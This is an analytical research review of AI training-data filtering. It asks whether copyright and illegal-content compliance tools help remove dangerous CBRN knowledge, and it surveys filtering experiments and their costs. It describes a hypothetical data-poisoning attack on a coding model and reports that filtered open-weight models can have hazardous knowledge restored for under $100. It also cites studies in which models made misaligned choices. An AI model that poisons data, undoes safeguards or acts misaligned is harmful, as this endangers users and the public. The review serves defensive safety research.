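In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its measures for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. Elsewhere, it says it filtered its training data for "quality and safety", but it doesn't say whether it used the same tools for both purposes. It also uses the U.S. Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. That list was made for trade policy and is now part of a training-data filter, but it is used for copyright compliance rather than safety.

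Google comes closest to describing a single set of tools for both copyright and illegal content. It lists deduplication, obeying robots.txt, "safety filtering" and quality filtering as the ways it respects copyright opt-outs for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about illegal content, it refers back to the same safety filtering, which may remove pornographic or violent material and anything that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material. Google also links this filtering to its commitment to advancing AI "safely and responsibly".

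This is weak evidence of a shared toolset, because safety filtering has no obvious role in respecting a copyright opt-out. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains nearly the same passage, so the company may have pasted an existing description into two boxes on the form. Google's examples are all standard targets of content moderation, and nothing in the passage suggests that the filter screens for knowledge about weapons.

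The other companies reveal less. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model, Meta says in two sentences that it cleaned, filtered, summarised and rated its data, and that it takes "proactive measures" to keep illegal content out. The AI Accountability Lab quotes similarly noncommittal wording from Microsoft, which "may use" measures to filter such content. The Lab also reports that xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) finds that Anthropic describes its training data only at a high level and names no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

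These documents reveal little about safety partly because of the template. Most scientific writing that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous is legal to publish, so a developer that removes it has no reason to mention this under illegal content. The template also has an optional field for other information about data processing, where a developer could describe a filter for CBRN knowledge. Google left that field blank for Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI and Meta wrote "N/A". The companies may still have such filters, but their summaries don't show whether they do.

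### EngGPT2's copyright filter

The Italian company Engineering describes its filters in more detail than any of those companies do. Its March 2026 report, *EngGPT2*, covers the cleaning its dataset suppliers had already done and the copyright filter Engineering added to comply with the AI Act. Besides the usual steps, the suppliers had checked licences and removed test questions, and several had masked email and public IP addresses. Engineering kept this work instead of designing its own cleaning process, partly because the suppliers' methods were well established.

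The copyright filter begins with a list of websites belonging to newspapers, broadcasters, publishers and scientific journals, including nature.com and bbc.co.uk. Pattern rules then detect signs of a published work, such as chapter headings, tables of contents and page numbers. Other rules detect copyright symbols, phrases such as "All rights reserved", and the identification numbers of books and articles. The filter combines these signals into a risk score and excludes records above a threshold.

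At least one signal appeared in 23.74 percent of records. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude 18.8 percent of the corpus, and a threshold of 0.4 would exclude 5.9 percent. The report does not state which threshold the company used for the final model. According to the report, the filter removes every page from a listed website. But the news category alone accounted for 7.88 percent of records, more than the 0.4 threshold would exclude in total, so some pages from listed sites may have passed the filter.

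These signals only loosely indicate whether a developer may use a text. The rules would flag the hypothetical gardening society's page if its footer contained a copyright symbol, even if the society was happy for anyone to train on the page. They also flag licence statements, which openly licensed pages often carry. A copied newspaper article with its headings and notices removed might pass.

EngGPT2's filter clearly passes the first two tests for a spillover, because Engineering built it to comply with the AI Act. On the available evidence it does not pass the third, since Engineering describes no safety use. A safety team could borrow the idea of combining weak signals into one score, but spam filters have done that for decades. The rest of the filter recognises publishers and legal notices, which would not help identify a dangerous protocol.

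The filter closest to a safety tool removed malicious code from StarCoderData, the source of much of the computer code in EngGPT2's training data. StarCoderData's own developers applied that filter. They had processed opt-out requests up to February 2023, about 18 months before the AI Act entered into force.

Excluding scientific publishers probably removed some dangerous biology by accident, along with much harmless science. That could make a model slightly safer, but it wouldn't be a spillover, because nobody reused the tool for safety. It would also be an unreliable way to remove dangerous knowledge, since many papers are available elsewhere on the web.

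### A simpler way to refuse training

Engineering had to guess which texts were under copyright. An opt-out signal lets owners state their wishes instead. At present, a website owner who wants to refuse AI training through robots.txt typically has to name each company's crawler and update the list whenever a new one appears. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler method, in which a few lines in robots.txt tell all crawlers at once that the owner does not want the site's content used for AI training.

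*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the opt-out signal isn't an official standard. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 each year. Its working group on AI preferences had already adopted two other drafts, one of which contains a similar mechanism, but many existing crawlers could read Kelley's version sooner. All four companies have promised to support his version by 2027, so it could become the usual method whatever the IETF decides.

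The signal covers only training. Publishers can't use it to accept search engines while refusing AI companies, or to stop a chatbot from using their pages to answer questions. Cooper finds the lack of a search option notable because Google and Microsoft together control almost the entire search market.

According to Cooper, the writing of the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable opt-outs, helped prompt the IETF group's work. Publishers had also been fighting AI companies in court and in standards bodies for years, so some kind of signal might have appeared without the Code. Still, the IETF work is a better example of a mandate encouraging a new tool than the TildeOpen developers' use of an old blocklist.

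However, an opt-out records what a website's owner wants, usually for commercial reasons, and doesn't indicate whether the content is dangerous. A cookery magazine might refuse training to protect its subscriptions, while an open-access virology journal might welcome it because its editors want as many readers as possible. People who post bomb-making instructions to spread them have no reason to opt out, so a crawler that obeyed every opt-out would still collect the instructions.

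A publisher could use the signal for safety. For example, a laboratory could add the lines to keep sensitive protocols on its website out of future models. This might be worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but it would work only with developers who respect the signal, and copies on other websites would remain available. The most sensitive protocols probably shouldn't be on a public website.

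### Provenance records and poisoned data

Provenance records seem more useful for safety than opt-outs, because knowing where a document came from can help explain why a model misbehaves. They could also help counter data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to change how the model behaves.

Suppose a coding model starts recommending an insecure program whenever users mention a certain bank. Its developer searches the training data and finds 300 documents that make the same recommendation. If the data contains only text, the developer can delete those documents but may miss others with different wording. If each document also has a source address and a collection date, the developer might discover that 280 of them came from three websites and first appeared in the same month. The developer could then inspect and remove everything else from those websites and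 warn other developers.

The confirmed uses of provenance in projects like these mostly concern licences and attribution. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the Data Provenance Initiative at MIT, which audited more than 1,800 text datasets and released a tool that lets developers trace the datasets' origins and filter them by licence. The developers of StarCoderData tracked provenance to comply with licences, and they offer a tool that checks generated code against the training data so that programmers can credit its source. Similarly, the Apertus developers use stored addresses to honour later opt-outs.

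By contrast, these copyright tools might make it possible to trace a harmful behaviour to its source. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe InnerProbe, a method that examines a model's internal activity as it writes and estimates which part of the training data contributed to the text. It is designed to detect the influence of particular authors' works. A safety team might similarly want to know which documents led a model to deceive its users. But a method that recognises a novelist's influence may not work for deception, which could come from thousands of unrelated texts.

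The EU's public summaries would do little to help against poisoning even if every provider completed them properly. A provider lists only the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, and an attacker could easily use an obscure website that isn't on the list. If a provider names Common Crawl without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether a poisoned page was online when the provider collected its data.

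The records developers keep privately are more likely to help with safety. A developer can't list the domains it crawled unless it has kept track of them, so the template gives it a reason to store source addresses it might otherwise have discarded. Those addresses could help its safety team investigate an attack. This is probably the most plausible route from the AI Act's copyright rules to a safety benefit, but it is an inference from the template's requirements. Developers also have other reasons to keep source addresses, such as finding out which websites improve a model.

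### A proposal to use a safety filter for copyright

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest a transfer in the opposite direction, from safety to copyright. They propose adapting work by Anthropic researchers, who trained classifiers to find CBRN knowledge in pretraining data. A developer might reuse the general approach to classification, the way of generating artificial training examples, and the tests of whether filtering has damaged the model's other abilities. Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that this would take substantial further research and new training data, and they don't report that anyone has done it.

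In their plan, the classifier would be one layer of a larger system. Perceptual hashes would find copies of protected images and videos, and a named-entity model would flag text that mentions authors, titles and publishers. The classifier would then try to separate copyrighted text from public-domain text, and a final step would compare what remained with databases of registered works.

The classifier may be the hardest part to build. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever wrote them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text alone. But whether copyright restricts the use of a text depends on facts that often don't appear in it, such as when the author died and whether the owner gave permission. A modern imitation of a Victorian ghost story could be under copyright while the original is free to use, even though the two read almost identically. Kyrychenko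 and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that copyright protects how something is expressed but not the facts or ideas in it.

Their proposal is some evidence against the supply view for copyright. If copyright law had already led developers to build good filters for recognising content, researchers looking for such a filter would have less reason to turn to work on weapons. They also found little evidence that AI companies systematically use perceptual hashing to check training data for copyrighted images, although video and social media platforms have long used it on uploads. Developers may have private filters that nobody has described, but the copyright measures they do describe mostly rely on web addresses, licences and opt-outs.

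## Whether such tools work on dangerous knowledge

Unlike most copyright filters, a filter for dangerous knowledge has to judge a text by its content. Since 2025, several teams have tested such filters by training one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with a sensitive subject removed. The teams also explain in their papers how they made each part of the filter, so readers can check whether any part came from compliance work.

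### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. To remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, it built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 of the biology papers that experts had collected for WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, and then checked each term for relevance. The paper also dropped terms that were too common in general biology.

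Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58 percent of the main training set, stayed in without further checks. In the full pipeline, a small classifier checks the rest, but the paper's two main models used it little or not at all. The training data for the "strong filter" model left out every document that the blocklist flagged, including about 34.5 million from the main training set. The "weak filter" model's main training set left out the same documents. That model used the classifier only in a short final stage of training on higher-quality text, where the classifier let nearly half of the flagged documents back in.

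The researchers preferred losing harmless biology text to missing dangerous text, so they set the classifier to remove any document it rated more than about 1 percent likely to be hazardous. In another version, they applied the classifier throughout and raised the threshold to 50 percent, which removed only 0.94 percent of the main training set.

On 868 four-choice questions about hazardous biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent, the weak-filter model 34.0 percent and the strong-filter model 35.4 percent. When the models instead had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent and the filtered models 26.8 and 24.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The second format is probably the better measure, because multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answer. For example, always choosing the longest answer in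 the original WMDP biology test gives a score of 46 percent. Average scores on four general tests changed little (56.1 percent without filtering, 57.9 with the weak filter and 55.5 with the strong one).

Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83 percent to the computation used in training. About two thirds of that went to generating and labelling text with a large language model, and less than a third to running the filter over the corpus. This supports the doubt raised earlier about how much a compliance pipeline would save a safety team, because the pipeline would provide only the part that used less compute. The compute figures also leave out the expert labour that goes into the examples. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

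The effects of filtering last longer than those of the unlearning methods discussed earlier. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

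However, filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers then added circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Those models resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. But no defence stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

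The results may also overstate how well the filter works, because the blocklist came from the same collection of papers as many of the test questions. A filter might do worse on dangerous knowledge that its designers had not thought to collect.

### Rare documents and false alarms

The problem of false alarms affects even filters that look accurate in tests. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a million documents are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It catches 950 of the 1,000 dangerous documents and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. The share of its removals that are dangerous is

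950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. If the target were something more common, such as spam that made up 5 percent of the corpus, an equally accurate classifier would remove 47,500 documents correctly and 9,500 wrongly. About 83 percent of its removals would then be correct.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* also flagged many harmless documents. In a test set where 36 percent of the documents were hazardous, 44 percent of those it flagged were hazardous. The share was probably much lower in the main training set. It was only about 11 percent if the 0.94 percent of documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not are a fair estimate of the hazardous ones. This isn't surprising, since the list includes terms common in ordinary medical writing, such as "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly".

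Using two filters in sequence helps. Suppose a blocklist flags 8.4 percent of the million documents, including 980 of the dangerous ones, and the classifier checks only those. With the same error rates as before, it would remove 931 dangerous documents and about 830 harmless ones, so just over half of its removals would be correct. In practice, the classifier would probably make more mistakes, because a harmless virology paper is harder to distinguish from a dangerous one than a recipe is.

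Low precision does more harm in a filter for dangerous knowledge than in most compliance filters. The pages a pornography filter removes by mistake are probably spread over many subjects, but a biological weapons filter makes most of its mistakes in biology, which developers want their models to know well. *Deep Ignorance* reduced this damage in the weak-filter model by replacing removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science in the final-stage data about the same.

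A compliance filter would also screen for the wrong signs. Obscene words, abusive language and bank account numbers are rare in scientific papers, and a dangerous protocol may appear in a well-written article in a reputable journal. Filters for text quality could make things worse by favouring such articles. At the 50 percent threshold, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed 0.94 percent of the main training set and 2.02 percent of the final-stage data, in which academic sources were much more common.

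### A one-third reduction at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapons. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25 percent. The researchers therefore measured the fall against the part of the original score that was above chance:

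(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

A model that had learned about 11.6 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 33.7 percent, and one that had learned about 7.7 percent would score 30.8 percent. By this measure, the filter removed about a third of the model's knowledge, which was small to begin with. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be from about 25 to 41 percent. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced knowledge by 50 percent on its multiple-choice questions, though the models and questions were different.

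The filter caused no significant loss in the team's tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. But Chen and colleagues had trouble predicting which classifier would work. They had no labelled documents to test the candidates on, so they generated some by having language models answer harmless and harmful exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best on these texts, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94.

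The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried using the small model to flag documents and the large one to check them. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest the filter may have failed because the real documents differed too much from the invented ones. If a classifier can do so well in a test and then fail on real documents about the same subject, its success at finding obscene or private material is weak evidence that it would find weapons knowledge.

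### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous details sometimes appear in otherwise harmless documents. If the hypothetical gardening page had a sentence on how its pesticide resembles a nerve agent, a document filter would have to keep or discard the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that could target just that sentence. In one version, the model reads the filtered tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them.

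Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a substitute and tried to preserve related biology. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, this was about a thirtieth of the filtered model's training computation with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth with token removal. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, with little or no loss in other subjects.

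Token removal was also much harder to reverse. Restoring medical knowledge in the largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which covered a different subject, used larger models and compared filtering with different safeguards. The durability of document filtering may therefore depend heavily on the setting.

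A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The one trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish words it has learned to use from words it hasn't.

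The method depends on good labels. When the researchers added a few errors to the labels, the filter became much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing far more text, if the model is large enough to learn the harmless material from what remains. Token classifiers outperformed the crude labels used to train them, while document classifiers did not. Token classifiers could therefore help a safety team that inherited rough labels from another project.

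### Filters meant to change behaviour

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model that was less likely to produce harmful text. They considered the usual blocklists of web addresses and obscene words inadequate because such lists miss subtler harms, and they noted that some developers were still filtering with a toxicity classifier from 2019. They trained their own classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens.

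The researchers rewrote much of the harmful text instead of only deleting it. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The worst passages became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. The researchers also put a marker in harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid text likely to lead to the marker. With these measures, the share of attacks that got harmful answers from their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

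Filtering alone seems to contribute less to this kind of safety. According to *Deep Ignorance*, Maini and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. The *Deep Ignorance* team tested several of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt with further training. They suspect this is because a model can learn to be abusive from ordinary language, whereas it needs precise facts to explain how to grow a pathogen, and a filter can remove most of the documents that contain those facts.

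*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews several experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Filtering out whole fields of science or engineering produced more durable safeguards than filtering out toxic text or narrow scientific topics. This is evidence against compliance filters as a source of safety tools, since they usually target content closer to toxic text than to a field of science.

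Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems worked better than filtering out text about AI. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On questions for which they had written no training documents, filtering reduced the share of misaligned choices from 40 to 22 percent. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

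The added documents still helped after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the added documents. Developers can get most of the improvement by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, which lowers scores on general benchmarks by no more than 4 percentage points. The models chose between two written options in these tests, so the results don't show how they would behave when acting on their own.

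### Where the parts came from

None of these experiments credits a compliance tool as part of its filter. The table shows what four of them used.

| Experiment | Starting corpus | Source of labels | Filter | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | DCLM, a web corpus | WMDP biology papers, plus labels from a language model | Blocklist written by a language model; general-purpose text classifier | WMDP biology questions |
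| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's own data | Texts labelled harmful or harmless | Small language model, adapted using Anthropic's method for screening chatbot use | WMDP questions |
| Rathi and Radford | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | An interpretability tool that finds medical concepts inside a model | Small language model built for the task | Medical texts and exams |
| Maini and colleagues | FineWeb, a web corpus | 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 | Text classifier and a language model | Attempts to get harmful answers |

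These parts came from general machine learning or from earlier safety work. Compliance work appears mainly as a precedent. *Deep Ignorance* cites the child-protection organisation Thorn to show that filtering is a recognised way to manage risk, and Thiel's study of LAION-5B to show that corpora contain harmful material. Chen and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had changed training data to reduce leaks of private information. These citations suggest that the safety researchers knew about such work, but not that they used its tools.

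Token filtering resembles a compliance method more than the others do, because personal-data scrubbing also hides a few words and keeps the rest of a document. But Rathi and Radford trace their idea to research on how individual tokens influence a model. They also mention GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from fragments in English documents. They cite the privacy papers on machine unlearning only among methods applied to finished models, which they hope to improve on.

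The clearest connections to compliance are in the starting corpora. FineWeb's developers removed adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses. *FineWeb2* (2025) credits this approach to RefinedWeb, the corpus filtered with the UT1 list. FineWeb's developers also masked email and public IP addresses before releasing the corpus, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). DCLM's developers adopted RefinedWeb's rule-based filters, according to *DataComp-LM*, and these may have included UT1. But in each experiment, the filtered and unfiltered models started from the same corpus, so these tools can't explain why the filtered model knew less.

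The safety researchers readily credited one another. For example, Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model for comparison, and the two projects share an author. If a compliance tool had been important to one of these filters, the researchers would probably have mentioned it. The main exception might be a company's internal software, which its employees may not think to cite.

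The public summaries described earlier don't show whether companies build their CBRN filters on top of their filters for illegal content, and the companies' other statements seem no more helpful. *Deep Ignorance* lists statements about filtering harmful content from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and criticizes all of them for not giving precise details of what the company removed, how much, or how it checked the results.

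The safety section of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists deduplication, the scrubbing of personal data and the removal of sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future models. Reflection had most of the filters that a compliance department might want, but they had not yet led to more specific safety filters. If the company extends its existing pipeline to weapons knowledge, that would be some evidence for the supply view, particularly if its engineers say that they reused the earlier tools.

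### Larger models and determined attackers

The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and it is unclear whether filtering works as well in those larger models. Moonshot removed cyberattack data from a much larger model, but as a commercial decision rather than a controlled experiment. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

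So far, filtering has had a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed texts on subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Unfiltered models became much better at viral proteins as they grew, while filtered ones improved more slowly.

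However, the average effect of filtering can hide serious gaps. The researchers measured how well the 3-billion-parameter protein model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data lowered the model's average score on those proteins by 0.124. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average might wrongly think that the filter had protected against the model's use in influenza research.

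Attackers can also put the missing knowledge back into an open-weight model. In the protein experiment, this cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. The same paper estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training data. *Deep Ignorance* had already argued that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since even the relatively harmless WMDP material was expensive to assemble. This argument is stronger for secret or scattered information than for published science. The WMDP biology papers came from PubMed, a public database.

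Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore through retraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a filtered corpus while repeatedly adjusting it to become worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but retraining after filtering alone takes so little text that 20 times as much may still be practical.

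A filter broad enough to work might also remove too much useful science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge share too many words and concepts for keyword rules to separate them. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training, so that the model learns both the science and when to refuse. Chen and colleagues had already objected to a similar use of markers because the model still learns the dangerous material, which users might then extract with clever prompts.

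Roland and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model stores most of what it learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module. A developer could switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved laboratories. For five combinations of subjects, this method takes about a fifth of the computation needed to train a separate filtered model for each combination. The method also removed knowledge much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive documents were labeled, as is likely in a real corpus.

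Search engines are a problem for all these methods, because a model that can look up a protocol doesn't need to remember it. Rathi and Radford reply that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, giving the developer's monitoring systems more chances to detect this. Their argument is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without a monitor.

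*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters for text quality when data is limited, and found that not filtering can work best with enough computation. Its experiments did not concern dangerous knowledge. But if the result holds for the largest developers, they will have less commercial reason to maintain elaborate filters. That would weaken the no-difference view, which assumes that developers would build these tools anyway, and legal duties might matter more for keeping the tools in use.

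## Where filtering for compliance can work against safety

If legal duties help keep data filters in use, the filters' side effects matter too. The diversion view is mainly about wasted effort, but a filter can also do direct harm by removing text that a safe model needs. Most measurements of this harm come from filters for obscene and abusive text.

### What C4's word list removed

C4's developers filtered their early web corpus with a blocklist from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. Shutterstock intended the list, titled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep rude words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. C4's developers used it to delete every page that contained any word on it.

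Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list had removed just under 8 percent of the documents (30 million of 395 million), but those held about 21 percent of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the documents that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single bad word is more likely to remove long pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4 percent chance of containing one, and a 10,000-word report has a 63 percent chance.

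The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42 percent of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled white-aligned English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier, and its counts imply a similar removal rate of 37 percent for African American English. But when native speakers read a sample of the texts labelled African American English, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest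 were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much everyday African American English the list removed, though the gap between dialects is too large to ignore.

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to do worse on text by and about the people it leaves out. This could become a safety problem if, for example, a company used such a model to moderate a forum and the model misclassified friendly slang as abuse.

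### What later corpora changed

Dodge and colleagues recommended against word blocklists, and several later developers dropped or softened them. RefinedWeb's developers filtered adult sites by address, which caused other mistakes, such as blocking blogging platforms. The FineWeb team adopted most of the C4 rules it tested, but *The FineWeb Datasets* does not list the bad-words rule among them. The *Olmo 3* developers looked for banned words only in web addresses, which removed roughly 1 percent of their pages.

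In *From Data to Device*, the German-first model's developers still use Shutterstock's list, but they remove a text only if more than 0.5 percent of its words are on the list. A long report that quotes one obscenity therefore stays in, but a forum post of under 200 words is still removed if it contains a single listed word.

Two other projects set the most toxic documents aside for researchers to study instead of deleting them. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes such a corpus for Portuguese models, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes one for a Hindi model. In the Hindi corpus, the toxic subset holds 0.6 percent of the documents and 1.7 percent of the text.

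Dropping the word list did not necessarily bring back the missing writing. Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up 0.07 percent of documents in C4 and 0.12 percent in RefinedWeb, but only about 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.01 percent in DCLM, the starting corpus for *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison is rough because these corpora draw on different crawls. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

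Quality filters may remove more mentions of people than harm filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and measured how many mentions of named people each removed. Shutterstock's list, a harm filter, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Two quality filters, which favour text resembling Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed between 11 and 45 percent of mentions, depending on the filter and group, and affected men more. They were also poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and over 90 percent of those the harm filters had flagged.

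### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Filtering out abuse might also remove examples a model could learn from. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding toxic text to a cleaned corpus.

Their explanation starts from how a model represents concepts. Each concept roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap, and a developer who suppresses one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* by its largest overlap with any other concept:

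*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for all *j* ≠ *i*

Here each *v* is a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is fully separate from the others, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another. If a model fits three concepts into two dimensions and spaces them evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If it puts two of them only 20 degrees apart, their entanglement rises to 0.94, but the third's can fall to 0.17. Li and colleagues suspected that models give common concepts more separate directions and crowd rare ones together. In a tiny model they built to test this, a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it.

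They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share from 4chan ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. To reduce toxicity in the finished models, they tried a written instruction to be respectful and steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan. An automated rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and lower numbers are better in every column.

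| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Error in predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
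| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4-only model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gave it much of the benefit with little loss of general ability, while strong steering damaged its general ability more than the C4-only model's. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. At higher percentages, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the C4-only model.

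The benefit also appeared after a common form of further training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After that training, the 10 percent model had a Toxigen score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained only on C4. After training on example answers alone, the gap was much smaller (37.6 against 39.3). With strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the C4-only model, but with only 200 attack prompts this difference could be chance.

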